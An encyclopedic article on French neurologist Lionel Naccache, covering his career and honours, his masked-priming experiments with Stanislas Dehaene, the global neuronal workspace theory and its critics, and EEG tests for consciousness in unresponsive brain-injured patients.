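# Lionel Naccache: neurologist and consciousness researcher

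## Training, hospital post, research team and honours

Lionel Naccache (born 27 March 1969 in Sarcelles, just north of Paris) is a French neurologist who studies consciousness. He heads the department of clinical neurophysiology at the Pitié-Salpêtrière, a large public teaching hospital in Paris. He is also a professor of physiology at Sorbonne University and co-leads a research team at the Paris Brain Institute, on the hospital's grounds.

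He first became known for experiments on unconscious perception. With the cognitive psychologist Stanislas Dehaene, he showed that the brain processes words and numbers flashed too briefly for anyone to see. The two became leading proponents of the global neuronal workspace, the theory that information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network selects it and makes it available to many specialised processes. Later he and his colleagues used the theory to look for consciousness in hospital patients who can neither speak nor move on request. He has also written many books for general readers, sat on France's national ethics committee and, in 2026, contributed to a commentary on the AI model Claude.

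### From medical school to the doctorate

In *Je voulais faire la physique de la philosophie*, a portrait by the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins (the French medical council), Naccache recalls that consciousness already interested him in his last years at school. He wanted to do "the physics of philosophy", by which he meant finding out how a person's questioning of himself takes material form. He chose medicine because it would give him an overall view of how the human body works, and he knew from the start that he wanted to do research.

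He entered the Necker-Enfants malades medical faculty, then part of the University of Paris V, in 1987. A year later he won a science place at the École normale supérieure in the rue d'Ulm, a small, highly selective school that trains many of France's academics. He studied at both at the same time. The curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Lionel Naccache* lists him at the École until 1992, at the medical faculty until 1993, and in a neurology residency in the Paris hospitals from 1994 to 1998.

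Naccache hesitated for a time between neurology and psychiatry. He had begun learning neurology as a student at the Salpêtrière under Michel Poisson, whom he remembers as an outstanding clinician. He told the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins that he chose neurology for its range. In a single consultation, a neurologist tests something as physical as reflexes and may also have to deal with the most complicated parts of a patient's mental life.

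In the same portrait, Naccache describes a difficulty that follows from this. When a patient or healthy volunteer reports an experience, a doctor can err by dismissing the report because it is subjective, or by taking it at face value because it is that person's psychological reality. He calls the right position between these errors the "good distance", and he considers finding it a permanent challenge for clinicians and researchers. He faces the problem constantly in his own research, which compares people's reports with recordings of their brains.

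According to his curriculum vitae, Naccache received his medical degree and his certification as a neurologist in 1998, and his PhD in cognitive neuroscience from the University of Paris VI in 2002. The medical council's timeline also dates the neuroscience thesis to 2002 and lists Dehaene as supervisor. The Paris Brain Institute profile *NACCACHE Lionel* lists both a "Ph.D. (1998)" and a "Cognitive Science Thesis (2002)", but the "Ph.D." is almost certainly a mistranslation of *doctorat en médecine*, the French medical doctorate. In 2005 he obtained the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, the French licence to supervise doctoral students.

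*Grâce à votre impôt, encouragez la recherche médicale d'excellence* (2025), a page from the Fondation pour la recherche médicale (FRM), a French charity that funds medical research, describes Naccache's meeting with Dehaene as decisive. His thesis dealt with how the brain processes words and numbers that reach it unconsciously. "Unconsciously" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, and depends on a distinction the philosopher Ned Block made prominent in the 1990s.

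Conscious access means that information becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action. Someone who sees the number 4 on a screen can name it, add it to another number or decide to press a button because of it. If the number passes too quickly, the person can do none of this on purpose, though the brain may still have registered it. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like to the one who has it, such as how the red of a traffic light looks, as opposed to the knowledge that one must stop.

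Access is much easier to study than the felt side of experience. An experimenter can ask people what they saw and compare trials in which they can answer with trials in which they can't. Nobody has an equally direct test for feeling, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it can occur without access. Naccache's experiments mainly concern access, and how far they also explain feeling is one of the main disputes about the theory he works with.

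### The hospital department and the PICNIC team

Naccache is a *professeur des universités–praticien hospitalier*, a French joint appointment that combines university teaching with treating patients in a public hospital. He holds the top grade of professor, the *classe exceptionnelle*. He was already head of clinical neurophysiology at the Pitié-Salpêtrière in 2016, and Academia Europaea's *Lionel Naccache* profile, revised on 3 June 2025, still lists him in that post. RISC's *Exploring consciousness at the edge with the Global Neuronal Workspace Theory* (2025), a notice for a lecture he gave that December, describes him as a neurologist at the hospital and a professor in Sorbonne University's medical faculty.

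A clinical neurophysiology department measures the electrical activity of the nervous system. Its staff send small currents along nerves to find where conduction fails, record from muscles, and measure the brain's responses to sounds, flashes or touches. They also use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. When large numbers of neurons near the surface of the brain are active together, their combined currents produce voltages that electrodes on the skin can detect. These voltages are only millionths of a volt. The skull blurs them, so EEG locates activity only roughly, but it times activity to within thousandths of a second. Doctors use EEG every day to diagnose epilepsy. Researchers often present the same stimulus many times and average the recordings, which cancels much of the unrelated activity and leaves the brain's typical response.

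EEG also lets doctors study consciousness without the patient having to do anything. After a severe brain injury, a person may lie in a coma, with eyes closed, and nobody can wake them. Some patients then begin to open their eyes and alternate between sleep and waking, but show no behavioural sign of awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Other patients are in a minimally conscious state, in which they show limited or fluctuating behaviour that doctors take as a sign of awareness. For example, their eyes may follow a moving mirror, or they may squeeze a hand on request in the morning but not in the afternoon.

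Both diagnoses depend on what an examiner can see, so a patient who is conscious but paralysed, or who no longer understands speech, may be misdiagnosed. In 2003, a year after his doctorate, Naccache set up a service at the hospital to assess such patients.

His research team is called PICNIC, for Physiological Investigations of Clinically Normal and Impaired Cognition. Its leadership has changed since the Paris Brain Institute's older profile of Naccache, which describes it as the team of Laurent Cohen, Naccache and Paolo Bartolomeo. The institute's *PICNIC* page, which includes news from as late as January 2026, names Bartolomeo, Naccache and Jacobo Sitt as the leaders and Cohen as a principal investigator. Bartolomeo is a neurologist who works on attention, perception and mental imagery, according to the institute's *BARTOLOMEO Paolo* page. Sitt, also a doctor by training, is a research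 director at INSERM, the French national institute for medical research.

Besides consciousness, the team studies how the brain reads and how injury disrupts reading, what the visual cortex does in blind people, and why some patients stop paying attention to one side of space after a stroke or other brain damage. Its members also look for treatments, including drugs, rehabilitation and stimulation of the brain through the skull. Across these projects, they study patients alongside healthy volunteers, using behavioural tests, brain scans, EEG and, in some cases, electrodes inside the brain. Studying patients helps because an injury that removes one ability and spares another can reveal that the two rely on separate processes, which is hard to see in a healthy brain. In December 2025 the Paris Brain Institute announced work by Esteban Munoz-Musat, Naccache, Thomas Andrillon and colleagues in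 Paris and Melbourne on mind blanking, the sensation of thinking about nothing at all.

By May 2025, Naccache had supervised 11 doctoral students, 22 master's students and 9 postdoctoral researchers, and had published more than 180 peer-reviewed articles. Much of the research funding came from charities. His curriculum vitae lists two grants from the Fondation pour la Recherche Médicale (FRM), of €300,000 for 2010–2012 and €380,000 for 2015–2017, and $150,000 a year from the James S. McDonnell Foundation, an American research funder, between 2013 and 2017.

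### Ethics committee and learned societies

From 2013 to 2022 Naccache was a member of the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), France's national advisory committee on ethics in the life sciences and health. The committee publishes opinions in its own name on questions such as assisted reproduction, genetic testing and the end of life. In his best-known end-of-life case, which was separate from his committee work, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, appointed him and two other doctors to examine Vincent Lambert, a patient whose family was divided over whether to keep him alive.

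His most prominent office in his field has been the presidency of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), an academic society founded in 1994. Its members include neuroscientists, doctors, psychologists and philosophers. The board nominates one president-elect each year, and voting members approve the choice in December. ASSC's *About Us* page lists Naccache as president for 2025, between Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz in 2024 and Kia Nobre in 2026, and its *Past Leadership* list gives the same year. The day he took over is less certain, because ASSC's *Speakers* list for the 2025 conference in Crete still lists him as president-elect. Dehaene had held the office twenty years earlier.

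Naccache now sits on the association's board as past president. He is also on the committee that awards its William James Prize for an outstanding publication on consciousness by a student or recent PhD. Since 2019 he has been a member of the Dana Alliance for Brain Initiatives, a network of neuroscientists who promote public understanding of brain research.

### Prizes and elections

The French Academy of Sciences has honoured him twice. The first award, in 2011, was the Le Goff, Lemonon, Houry, Laveran prize. It is probably named after benefactors, because gifts and legacies fund many of the academy's prizes. At about the same time, *Consciences et perturbations de la conscience*, a dossier by Le Moal, Naccache and colleagues in the academy's newsletter, presented experimental work on consciousness and its disturbances. The title of Naccache's article, "Neuroscience of consciousness: from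 theory to the patient's bedside", also fairly describes the direction his career had taken.

The second and larger award, the Lamonica neurology prize of 2016, is worth €110,000 and is open to scientists of any nationality who work in a French laboratory. The winner keeps €20,000 and spends the other €90,000 on two years of postdoctoral research. The Académie des sciences' *Séance solennelle* (2016), the booklet for the award ceremony, credits Naccache with the first demonstration that the brain processes words, numbers and symbols unconsciously. It also mentions his work on coma and related states, and a sound test for patients who cannot communicate.

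The citation oversimplifies who did what. Prizes for one person tend to leave out collaborators, and Naccache carried out both the experiments and the sound test with co-authors, Dehaene prominent among them. The word "first" is also generous, since psychologists had been reporting effects of unseen words from the early 1980s. The academy's praise for the combination of psychological experiments with brain imaging and EEG was better justified. In Paris Brain Institute's *Lionel Naccache, world specialist of consciousness, awarded by the Academy of sciences* (2016), Naccache said he took the prize as encouragement to go on working "on the boundaries of the objective and subjective".

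In 2017 Naccache received the Pierre Simon prize, an award for work in ethics, in the category "Éthique et réflexion". The award may have been for his writing, since a book won the same category in 2016, according to Espace éthique, an ethics centre for the Paris region. In 2023 the journal *Revue Neurologique* gave him its prize for a book on the brain.

In 2021 the National Academy of Medicine, which gives prizes to reward or encourage medical research, awarded Naccache its Éloi Collery prize. Académie nationale de médecine's *Lauréats 2021* (2021) lists it among that year's twelve general prizes, separate from those for particular branches of medicine and surgery. In 2025 the members of Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy for the sciences and humanities, elected him an ordinary member in its physiology and neuroscience section.

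## Experiments on unconscious perception and the workspace theory

Dehaene, Naccache's thesis supervisor, now holds the chair of experimental cognitive psychology at the Collège de France. He has written that he and Naccache both think science can study consciousness through behavioural experiments and brain imaging.

Naccache and his colleagues first had to find out how much the brain does with a stimulus that the person doesn't see. Their main tool was masked priming, in which a stimulus too brief to see (the prime) changes the response to a later, visible one (the target). Psychologists had used the method for years, but flaws in the checks for awareness had undermined most of the early reports, as Naccache and his co-authors acknowledged in *A direct intracranial record of emotions evoked by subliminal words* (2005).

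### The masked number experiment

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues published "Imaging unconscious semantic priming" in *Nature* in 1998. Participants saw a number and pressed one button if it was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. The numbers were 1, 4, 6 and 9, written as digits or as words.

In a trial where the right-hand button means "larger than 5", a string of random letters appears for 71 milliseconds, followed by the word FOUR for 43 milliseconds. A second string of random letters then covers the same spot for another 71 milliseconds, followed by the digit 9 for 200. The participant notices some flickering letters and a 9, and presses the right-hand button. The trial is incongruent because four is smaller than 5, so the hidden word required the left hand. If the hidden word had been SIX, prime and target would have required the same hand, and the trial would have been congruent.

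Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, report in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) that twelve people each did 512 such trials in the original. On average, these participants answered about 24 milliseconds faster on congruent trials, so the primes affected their speed even though they hadn't seen them.

The brain recordings showed where the delay came from. Each side of the motor cortex controls the opposite hand, so a difference in activity between the two sides reveals which hand the brain is preparing to move. The team measured this difference with EEG and with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. *The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) describes two stages in the EEG result. In the example above, FOUR first causes a slight preparation of the left hand, which the much larger response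 to the visible 9 then overrides. Participants swapped the meaning of the buttons halfway through the experiment, so their brains were applying a recent instruction to a number they hadn't noticed, rather than relying on a fixed association between small numbers and one hand.

To check that the primes were invisible, the researchers tested two further groups, of six and seven people. One group judged whether a prime was present, and the other whether it was a number or a random string. Performance is usually given as d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of trial apart and is zero for pure guessing. Someone who answers "number" on 54% of the trials with a number and on 46% of those without one has a d′ of 0.2. The two groups scored 0.3 and 0.2, which did not differ significantly from guessing. The researchers had chosen 43 milliseconds because it was the longest duration for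 which this held.

### Did the brain process the meaning, and was the prime really unseen?

The title of the *Nature* paper contains the word "semantic", but critics doubted whether the result depended on meaning. The experiment used only four numbers, each repeated many times as prime and target, so participants could have learned to link the shape of a 4 directly to responding with a particular hand. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald had shown that such shortcuts exist. After people had repeatedly classified "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, the hidden word "smile", made of fragments of both, pushed them towards the "unpleasant" response.

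Naccache and Dehaene replied with an experiment in which some numbers appeared only as primes. Participants never responded to those numbers, so they could not have learned a response to them, but the numbers still produced priming. Dehaene reported that others had replicated this result, and that he knew of one failure. Greenwald and Abrams then joined Naccache and Dehaene for a study in which participants compared two-digit numbers with 55. *Long-Term Semantic Memory Versus Contextual Memory in Unconscious Number Processing* again found priming from numbers that had never been targets.

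Another result is even harder to explain unless the brain processes the hidden word's meaning. A hidden NINE speeds the response to a visible 9 more than a hidden SIX does, although both words require the same button press and neither looks like the digit. The benefit also shrinks as the difference between the hidden and visible numbers grows, so the brain must have registered something about quantity.

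The doubt about awareness has proved more serious. Meyen and colleagues argue that researchers in this field have compared quantities that are not comparable. In their example, newborn girls weigh a little less than boys on average, and someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55% of the time. Yet the average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys differ very clearly. Both results rest on the same information, but averaging makes the second look stronger. In the same way, a clear average difference in reaction time can coexist with near-chance guessing about the prime, even if the brain has no more information in one task than in the other.

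To compare the tasks fairly, they repeated the behavioural part of the 1998 experiment with 24 volunteers. They labelled the faster half of each person's trials "congruent" and the slower half "incongruent". These labels were right 54.93% of the time, and the same volunteers' direct judgments of the primes were right 54.87% of the time. There was a priming effect of 12 milliseconds, half the original, but reaction times carried no more information about the prime than deliberate guesses did.

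This time, participants also guessed significantly better than chance. When the team reduced the data to the size of one of the original visibility tests, with seven people and 112 trials each, the result was no longer significant. The 1998 participants may well have had the same slight ability, which the original tests were too small to detect.

Later work extends the problem to brain imaging. Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, reanalysed 80 experimental conditions from 16 fMRI studies and found evidence of unconscious processing in only eight.

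This criticism doesn't dispute that the primes affected people's responses or that quantity mattered, so the evidence about meaning stands. It does weaken the claim that these effects occurred without any awareness. How much that matters depends on what counts as awareness. A person who reports seeing nothing but guesses right 55% of the time is unaware by their own account but not by a strict test of performance.

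### Attention to the right moment, and words that frighten

Psychologists had usually assumed that unconscious processing is automatic and needs no attention. Naccache suspected that priming experiments only made it look that way. The target normally appears at the same moment on every trial, so participants learn to concentrate on that moment, and the prime, which comes just before, may receive some of that attention.

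Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002), in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*, tested whether unconscious priming depends on attention to when the target appears. Three groups of 12 people compared target numbers with 5, with primes shown for only 29 milliseconds. In the first experiment, the target came either at a fixed time or at an unpredictable one. The priming effect was 19 milliseconds when people could predict the target's timing, and absent when they couldn't. In the second, the numbers appeared within a continuous stream of masks, and a green square appeared about half a second before one third of the targets to signal that they were coming. The priming effect was 13.5 milliseconds with the square and 0.7 milliseconds without it.

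The third experiment used the words "tôt" (early) and "tard" (late) as cues, which correctly predicted when the target would appear on 80% of trials. Priming for early targets was 14.4 milliseconds after "tôt" but only 2.5 milliseconds after "tard", too little to distinguish from zero.

People were slower when they weren't attending, so the effect of the prime might have faded before they answered. To rule this out, the researchers compared the slower attended responses with the faster unattended ones. Priming was still 16.4 milliseconds for the attended responses and only 3.8 milliseconds for the unattended ones.

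None of the 36 participants reported seeing a prime, and the average d′ in each experiment was within 0.1 of zero. That is a better result than in 1998, though the paper lacks the direct comparison that Meyen and colleagues now ask for. The difference between attended and unattended trials was its main finding, and it changed the picture of the unconscious mind by showing that what the brain does with an unseen number depends on what the person is consciously preparing for. In 2016 a team led by Naccache reached a similar conclusion about unseen words with several meanings, as the Paris Brain Institute describes in *unconscious under conscious influence*.

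In the 2005 paper on emotional words, Naccache and his colleagues tried to avoid the weakness of reaction times by recording from inside the brain. They studied three people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Some of the electrodes were in the amygdala, a structure that responds to threat. The researchers flashed masked words, some threatening and some neutral, and found that the amygdala responded differently to the two kinds more than 800 milliseconds after the word. Since the two kinds differed in meaning, some part of the brain must have processed what the words meant. Three patients is a very small sample, but recordings from inside the brain avoid much of the blurring that affects EEG from the scalp.

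### How the workspace theory explains the difference

In *Cerebral mechanisms of word masking and unconscious repetition priming*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2001) scanned people viewing masked and visible words to find out what distinguishes stimuli people see from those they process without seeing. Participants picked the masked word from two alternatives correctly 52.9% of the time. The masked words still affected a reading area in the left hemisphere, which responded less to a word when the same word had just appeared unseen, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case. Visible words produced far more activity, which reached the parietal and prefrontal cortex, and distant regions became more strongly linked.

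The theory that Dehaene and Naccache used to explain this contrast has several authors. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988, in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. He described a mind made up of many unconscious specialists that share information through a common exchange. In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned the idea into a model of neurons and simulated it on a computer. Dehaene and Naccache then brought the model together with the experimental evidence in a long article in *Cognition* in 2001. Naccache was therefore neither the originator of the workspace idea nor an author of the first neuronal model. His contribution to the theory begins with the 2001 synthesis and the experiments behind it. (Kerszberg's share is easily lost. A slide by Dehaene (2026), in *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*,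 credits the 1998 model to "Dehaene & Changeux".)

According to the theory, specialised groups of neurons process the visible 9 in the example trial, including its shape, its identity as a digit, its quantity and the hand movement it calls for. These groups work in parallel and unconsciously, and they also process the masked FOUR. Attention selects the 9 from among many other signals, such as the hum of the computer or the pressure of the chair, and strengthens the activity that represents it.

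The next stage is ignition, a sudden spread of activity across the brain. Neurons with long fibres connect the prefrontal and parietal cortex with each other and with the sensory areas. When the signal from the 9 reaches these neurons, they send activity back to the areas it came from, which then excite them more strongly. A weak signal dies out in this loop, but above a certain strength the loop sustains itself and ignition occurs. The change is nearly all-or-nothing, and Dehaene compares it to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

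Workspace theorists associate ignition with the P3b, a large EEG wave that typically begins around 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. A late response alone can't be the sign of consciousness, because the amygdala's response to unseen words in the 2005 experiment came even later. The theory also requires the activity to be widespread and self-sustaining.

After ignition, the workspace broadcasts the 9 to the rest of the brain, which gives the participant conscious access to it. In the theory, being conscious of the 9 is the same thing as having it available throughout the brain.

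The workspace has limited capacity. While neurons that represent one item, such as the digit 9, hold the workspace, they suppress rival activity, so other contents enter later or fade. This would explain the attentional blink, in which people who spot one target in a rapid stream of letters often miss a second one that follows within about half a second.

The attentional blink also shows that a stimulus can go unseen for different reasons. In 2006 Dehaene, Changeux, Naccache, Jérôme Sackur and Claire Sergent divided processing into subliminal, preconscious and conscious. A subliminal stimulus, such as FOUR between its masks, is too weak to cause ignition even when a person is paying attention. A preconscious stimulus, such as the missed second letter in the blink, is strong enough, but the person's attention is elsewhere. It can still become conscious if the person attends to it before it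 fades. A conscious stimulus, such as the visible 9, is both strong enough and attended to.

### Access and experience

The best-known philosophical dispute about the theory also concerns preconscious processing. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that scientists mix up access and phenomenal consciousness. The workspace theory was an obvious target because it is a theory of access. In the issue of *Cognition* that carried the 2001 synthesis, Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, proposed instead that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that makes information globally available. On that view, an account of the availability leaves out what produces it. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) repeats the complaint, saying that the theory tends to conflate raw experience with access.

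Block made the objection more concrete in 2007 in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, which drew on a classic experiment by George Sperling. People who glimpse a grid of 12 letters say they saw all of them but can name only about four. If a tone just after the grid vanishes indicates one row, they can name most of that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that they experienced all the letters but had access to only a few, so experience "overflows" access. Under the 2006 division, the unnamed letters were preconscious, but Block holds that people may still experience preconscious information.

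Naccache answered in 2018, in "Why and how access consciousness can account for phenomenal consciousness". According to *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, he raises five major problems for Block's distinction and argues from within the workspace framework. His central claim is that a strict theory of access can account for conscious experience without a second, richer kind of consciousness. In Sperling's experiment, "I saw a grid full of letters" is a report, so the participant has accessed that general content. The individual letters are in the brain and available on demand, which can make the scene seem fully detailed, but the participant isn't conscious of each one until attention selects it.

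This works well against the argument from Sperling, because an experience that people can't report even to themselves can't be what makes them say they saw everything. The psychologist Morten Overgaard, whose view the same article summarises, also judges that existing data don't demonstrate overflow and that demonstrating it would be very difficult. But if every piece of evidence has to pass through access, no experiment of this kind can rule out experience without access either. Naccache's reply also leaves Block's 2001 point largely unanswered, because an account of which contents are conscious doesn't explain why having them feels like anything.

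### The Cogitate test

The claims about the brain are easier to test. In 2025 the Cogitate consortium published in *Nature* a joint test of the workspace theory and its rival, integrated information theory. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a network acts on itself as a single whole, and it arises mainly in the back of the cortex. Dehaene helped write the predictions and is an author of the paper; Naccache is not an author. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

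The 256 participants watched for a few specified targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The consortium used fMRI with 120 of them and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, with 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the brain.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether prefrontal activity contains the content of experience, as the workspace theory requires. A computer could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time using recordings from prefrontal electrodes, against 50% by chance, and it could do so even when the images were irrelevant to the task. Its accuracy was more than 95% with recordings from the back of the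 brain. But prefrontal activity held no detectable information about which particular face or object a person was seeing, though participants were plainly conscious of this. They were also plainly conscious of whether a face pointed left, right or forward, but this could be decoded from prefrontal activity only with MEG, at 35% accuracy against 33% by chance, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

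The results fit the theory less well on timing. Its proponents had predicted a burst of prefrontal ignition when an image appears, none while it stays, and another when it vanishes, because the blank screen is new content. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, since some electrodes in visual areas did show the pattern.

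The third prediction was that the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronize with the areas that respond to faces or objects. The measure chosen in advance didn't show this, but an exploratory one did. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because the sustained synchrony it requires at the back of the brain was missing.

Defenders of the workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace*. They pointed out that ignition did occur within the predicted time after an image appeared, regardless of how long the image lasted or whether it mattered to the task. They added that a study with only visible stimuli couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

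The last point is fair, because masking experiments are designed to isolate that difference. Still, the theory's proponents had accepted beforehand that it predicted a second burst. The defenders also count synchrony with frontal areas as a success, although it appeared only in the exploratory analysis.

Naccache co-authored the protocol for a follow-up on monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), with Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, two leading supporters of the rival integrated information theory. The protocol includes no strong workspace prediction for the moment when a stimulus disappears, so the animal experiments are unlikely to settle why the second burst was missing in humans.

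## Testing for consciousness in patients who cannot respond

Doctors judge whether a brain-injured patient is conscious mainly by looking for behaviour too complex to be a reflex. Their standard tool is the revised Coma Recovery Scale, whose 23 items cover hearing, vision, movement, oral responses, communication and arousal. Steadily following a moving object with the eyes is a sign of the minimally conscious state, whereas a brief flick of the eyes towards it is compatible with the vegetative state. Doctors who rely on general impressions often misjudge which state a patient is in. Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues (2012), in *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities in patients*, cite a study of 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed they were vegetative. The scale showed that 18 were minimally conscious.

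Even a careful examination can miss a conscious patient who is paralysed or no longer understands speech. One patient at the Pitié-Salpêtrière, paralysed by a nerve disease, could only move their neck slightly sideways, which an experienced intensive-care neurologist happened to notice.

In 2003, Naccache set up a service that assesses patients who cannot respond. It had seen more than 500 of them by the time the Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins published its portrait of him. The service's best-known tool is the local-global test, which checks the brain's response to sounds for a sign of consciousness.

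### How the local-global test works

Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues introduced the local-global test in *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities* (2009). Naccache was the last-named author, usually the senior researcher on a biomedical paper. The lead author, Tristan Bekinschtein, had been working on impaired consciousness in Buenos Aires and Cambridge. In another study, he and other colleagues played patients a tone and, after a short gap, blew a puff of air at the eye. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative learned to expect the puff, which seems to require holding the tone in mind across the gap. The local-global test relies on the same assumption, that a person needs consciousness to keep information active over time.

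The patient wears earphones and hears groups of five short sounds, each group lasting less than a second. In one block of the test, the usual group is four low tones followed by a high one. This group plays 20 to 30 times in a row so that the listener can learn it. After that, about one group in five has five identical low tones instead.

The high tone in the usual group is a local change because it differs from the four tones just before it. It produces the mismatch negativity, an early EEG wave that appears in healthy listeners about 120 to 180 milliseconds after the fifth tone begins. The auditory cortex produces this response automatically, even when the listener has heard the same group dozens of times and expects the high tone.

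Five identical low tones contain no local change, but in this block they break the pattern, which is a global change. To notice it, the listener has to remember the usual group for several seconds and compare the new one with it. Listeners who do this show a P3b, the late brain wave that workspace theorists associate with ignition. The automatic response to novelty can't explain this large response, because the five tones are identical. In other blocks five identical tones are the usual group, and comparing the two kinds of block lets researchers measure the local and global responses separately.

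Patients are asked to count the rare groups silently. A net of 256 electrodes records their EEG during the full test, which takes about half an hour.

### Healthy, distracted and sleeping listeners

In the 2009 study, a demanding visual task eliminated the late response in healthy listeners and left the early one intact. The listeners couldn't report afterwards that the sounds had followed an overall pattern. But in a later experiment, *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, Marti, Thibault and Dehaene found that the late response could persist during a visual task, though further analysis suggested that the task hadn't fully distracted people from the sounds. The late response evidently doesn't require undivided attention.

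The global response does seem to require noticing the pattern. Naccache's group also ran a version of the test that measures the widening of the pupils. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* reports that when healthy people listened without being told to count, only those who discovered the rule for themselves showed the global response. Paris Brain Institute's *Sleep reduces brain’s capacity to predict* describes 2015 work by Melanie Strauss, Sitt, Naccache, Dehaene and others, in which the sleeping brain still registered sounds and became accustomed to frequent ones but no longer made predictions about them.

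### What the test finds in patients

The 2009 paper included only eight patients. Three of the four minimally conscious patients showed the global response, and none of the four in a vegetative state did. Faugeras, Naccache and colleagues then collected 100 recordings at the bedside. They discarded two because the patients were sedated and 33 because the signal quality was poor, since intensive-care equipment creates electrical noise and unsedated patients move. The remaining 65 came from 49 patients, some of whom the team tested more than once.

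| Group | Recordings | Local response | Global response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Conscious patients | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 28 | 9 | 4 |
| Patients in a vegetative state | 24 | 6 | 2 |

The two vegetative patients with a global response showed clear behavioural signs of consciousness three and four days later. Of the 20 other vegetative patients, only two recovered such signs within a week. Faugeras and colleagues concluded that the EEG had detected consciousness before the doctors could. That is the most likely explanation, but it is based on only two patients, who may have regained consciousness after the recording. Even if both results were false alarms, the test was negative in 22 of the 24 vegetative recordings.

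The test's main weakness is that conscious people often fail it. Of the 41 recordings from conscious and minimally conscious patients, only 11 showed the global response, a sensitivity of 27%. Even among the 13 recordings from plainly conscious patients, six lacked it. To pass, a patient must hear the tones, understand the instructions, remember them, keep the usual group in mind and stay alert for half an hour. Brain injury can damage any of these abilities while leaving the patient conscious.

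A slow change in the EEG builds up while a person waits for something to happen. As a group, patients who showed this sign of anticipation before the fifth tone also showed the global response, and those without it did not. Many of the patients who failed the test may therefore not have been following the sequence. This makes a global response good evidence of consciousness, but its absence only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. A positive result also helps with prognosis, according to the 2021 paper *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness*.

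### From one test to many

One way round the problem is to look for signs of consciousness that don't depend on the patient doing a task. Jacobo Sitt, now co-leader of the PICNIC team, led the main early attempt. In a 2014 paper in *Brain*, he, Naccache and colleagues compared many EEG measures. They used 181 recordings, 75 from vegetative patients, 68 from minimally conscious patients, 24 from conscious patients and 14 from healthy volunteers. Besides the responses to sounds, they measured the strength of brain rhythms, the complexity of the signal and how much information distant parts of the scalp recording shared.

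The most reliable signs of consciousness were the power of slow rhythms, complexity and information sharing. The importance of sharing fits the workspace theory, in which conscious information spreads across the brain. A computer program that combined the measures separated vegetative from minimally conscious patients better than any single measure did, with an accuracy score just under 0.8. This score is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen minimally conscious patient above a randomly chosen vegetative one, so guessing would give 0.5. A perfect score would not necessarily be ideal, because the bedside diagnoses the program was meant to match are sometimes wrong.

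Information sharing has since performed only moderately well when used alone. *Brain-scale cortico-cortical functional connectivity in the delta-theta band is a robust signature* (2020) tested it on resting EEG from 145 patients and obtained a score of 0.66. In the frequency range that had worked best in patients, the measure also failed to generalise to deep sleep and anaesthesia, which a general measure of consciousness should detect.

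Brain scans can add information that EEG misses. A 2021 study led from Liège and co-authored by Naccache included 135 patients, 48 of whom doctors had judged unresponsive at the bedside. Positron emission tomography (PET), which shows how much energy different parts of the brain use, classified 32 of the 48 as minimally conscious, according to the University of Liège's *Publication in Annals of Neurology*. These patients' scans resembled those of minimally conscious patients, which doesn't prove that they were aware of anything but is a good reason to test beyond the bedside examination.

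The Pitié-Salpêtrière group now combines all these methods. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024, with Naccache as last author) describes 349 intensive-care patients whom the group assessed between 2009 and 2021. An assessment typically takes a week and includes repeated examinations, EEG and scans. Neurologists, intensive-care doctors, radiologists and neuroscientists then meet to agree on a good, poor or uncertain prognosis. Trainees speak first so that senior colleagues don't sway them. The team holds a separate meeting to discuss whether to continue treatment.

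The team has no formula for weighing the results, but it has rules for when to doubt them. If the doctors suspect that a patient is deaf, they give little weight to a missing response to sounds. They are also wary of a global response in a patient who lacks the earlier responses, because a brain that hasn't registered the tones can hardly have detected a break in their pattern.

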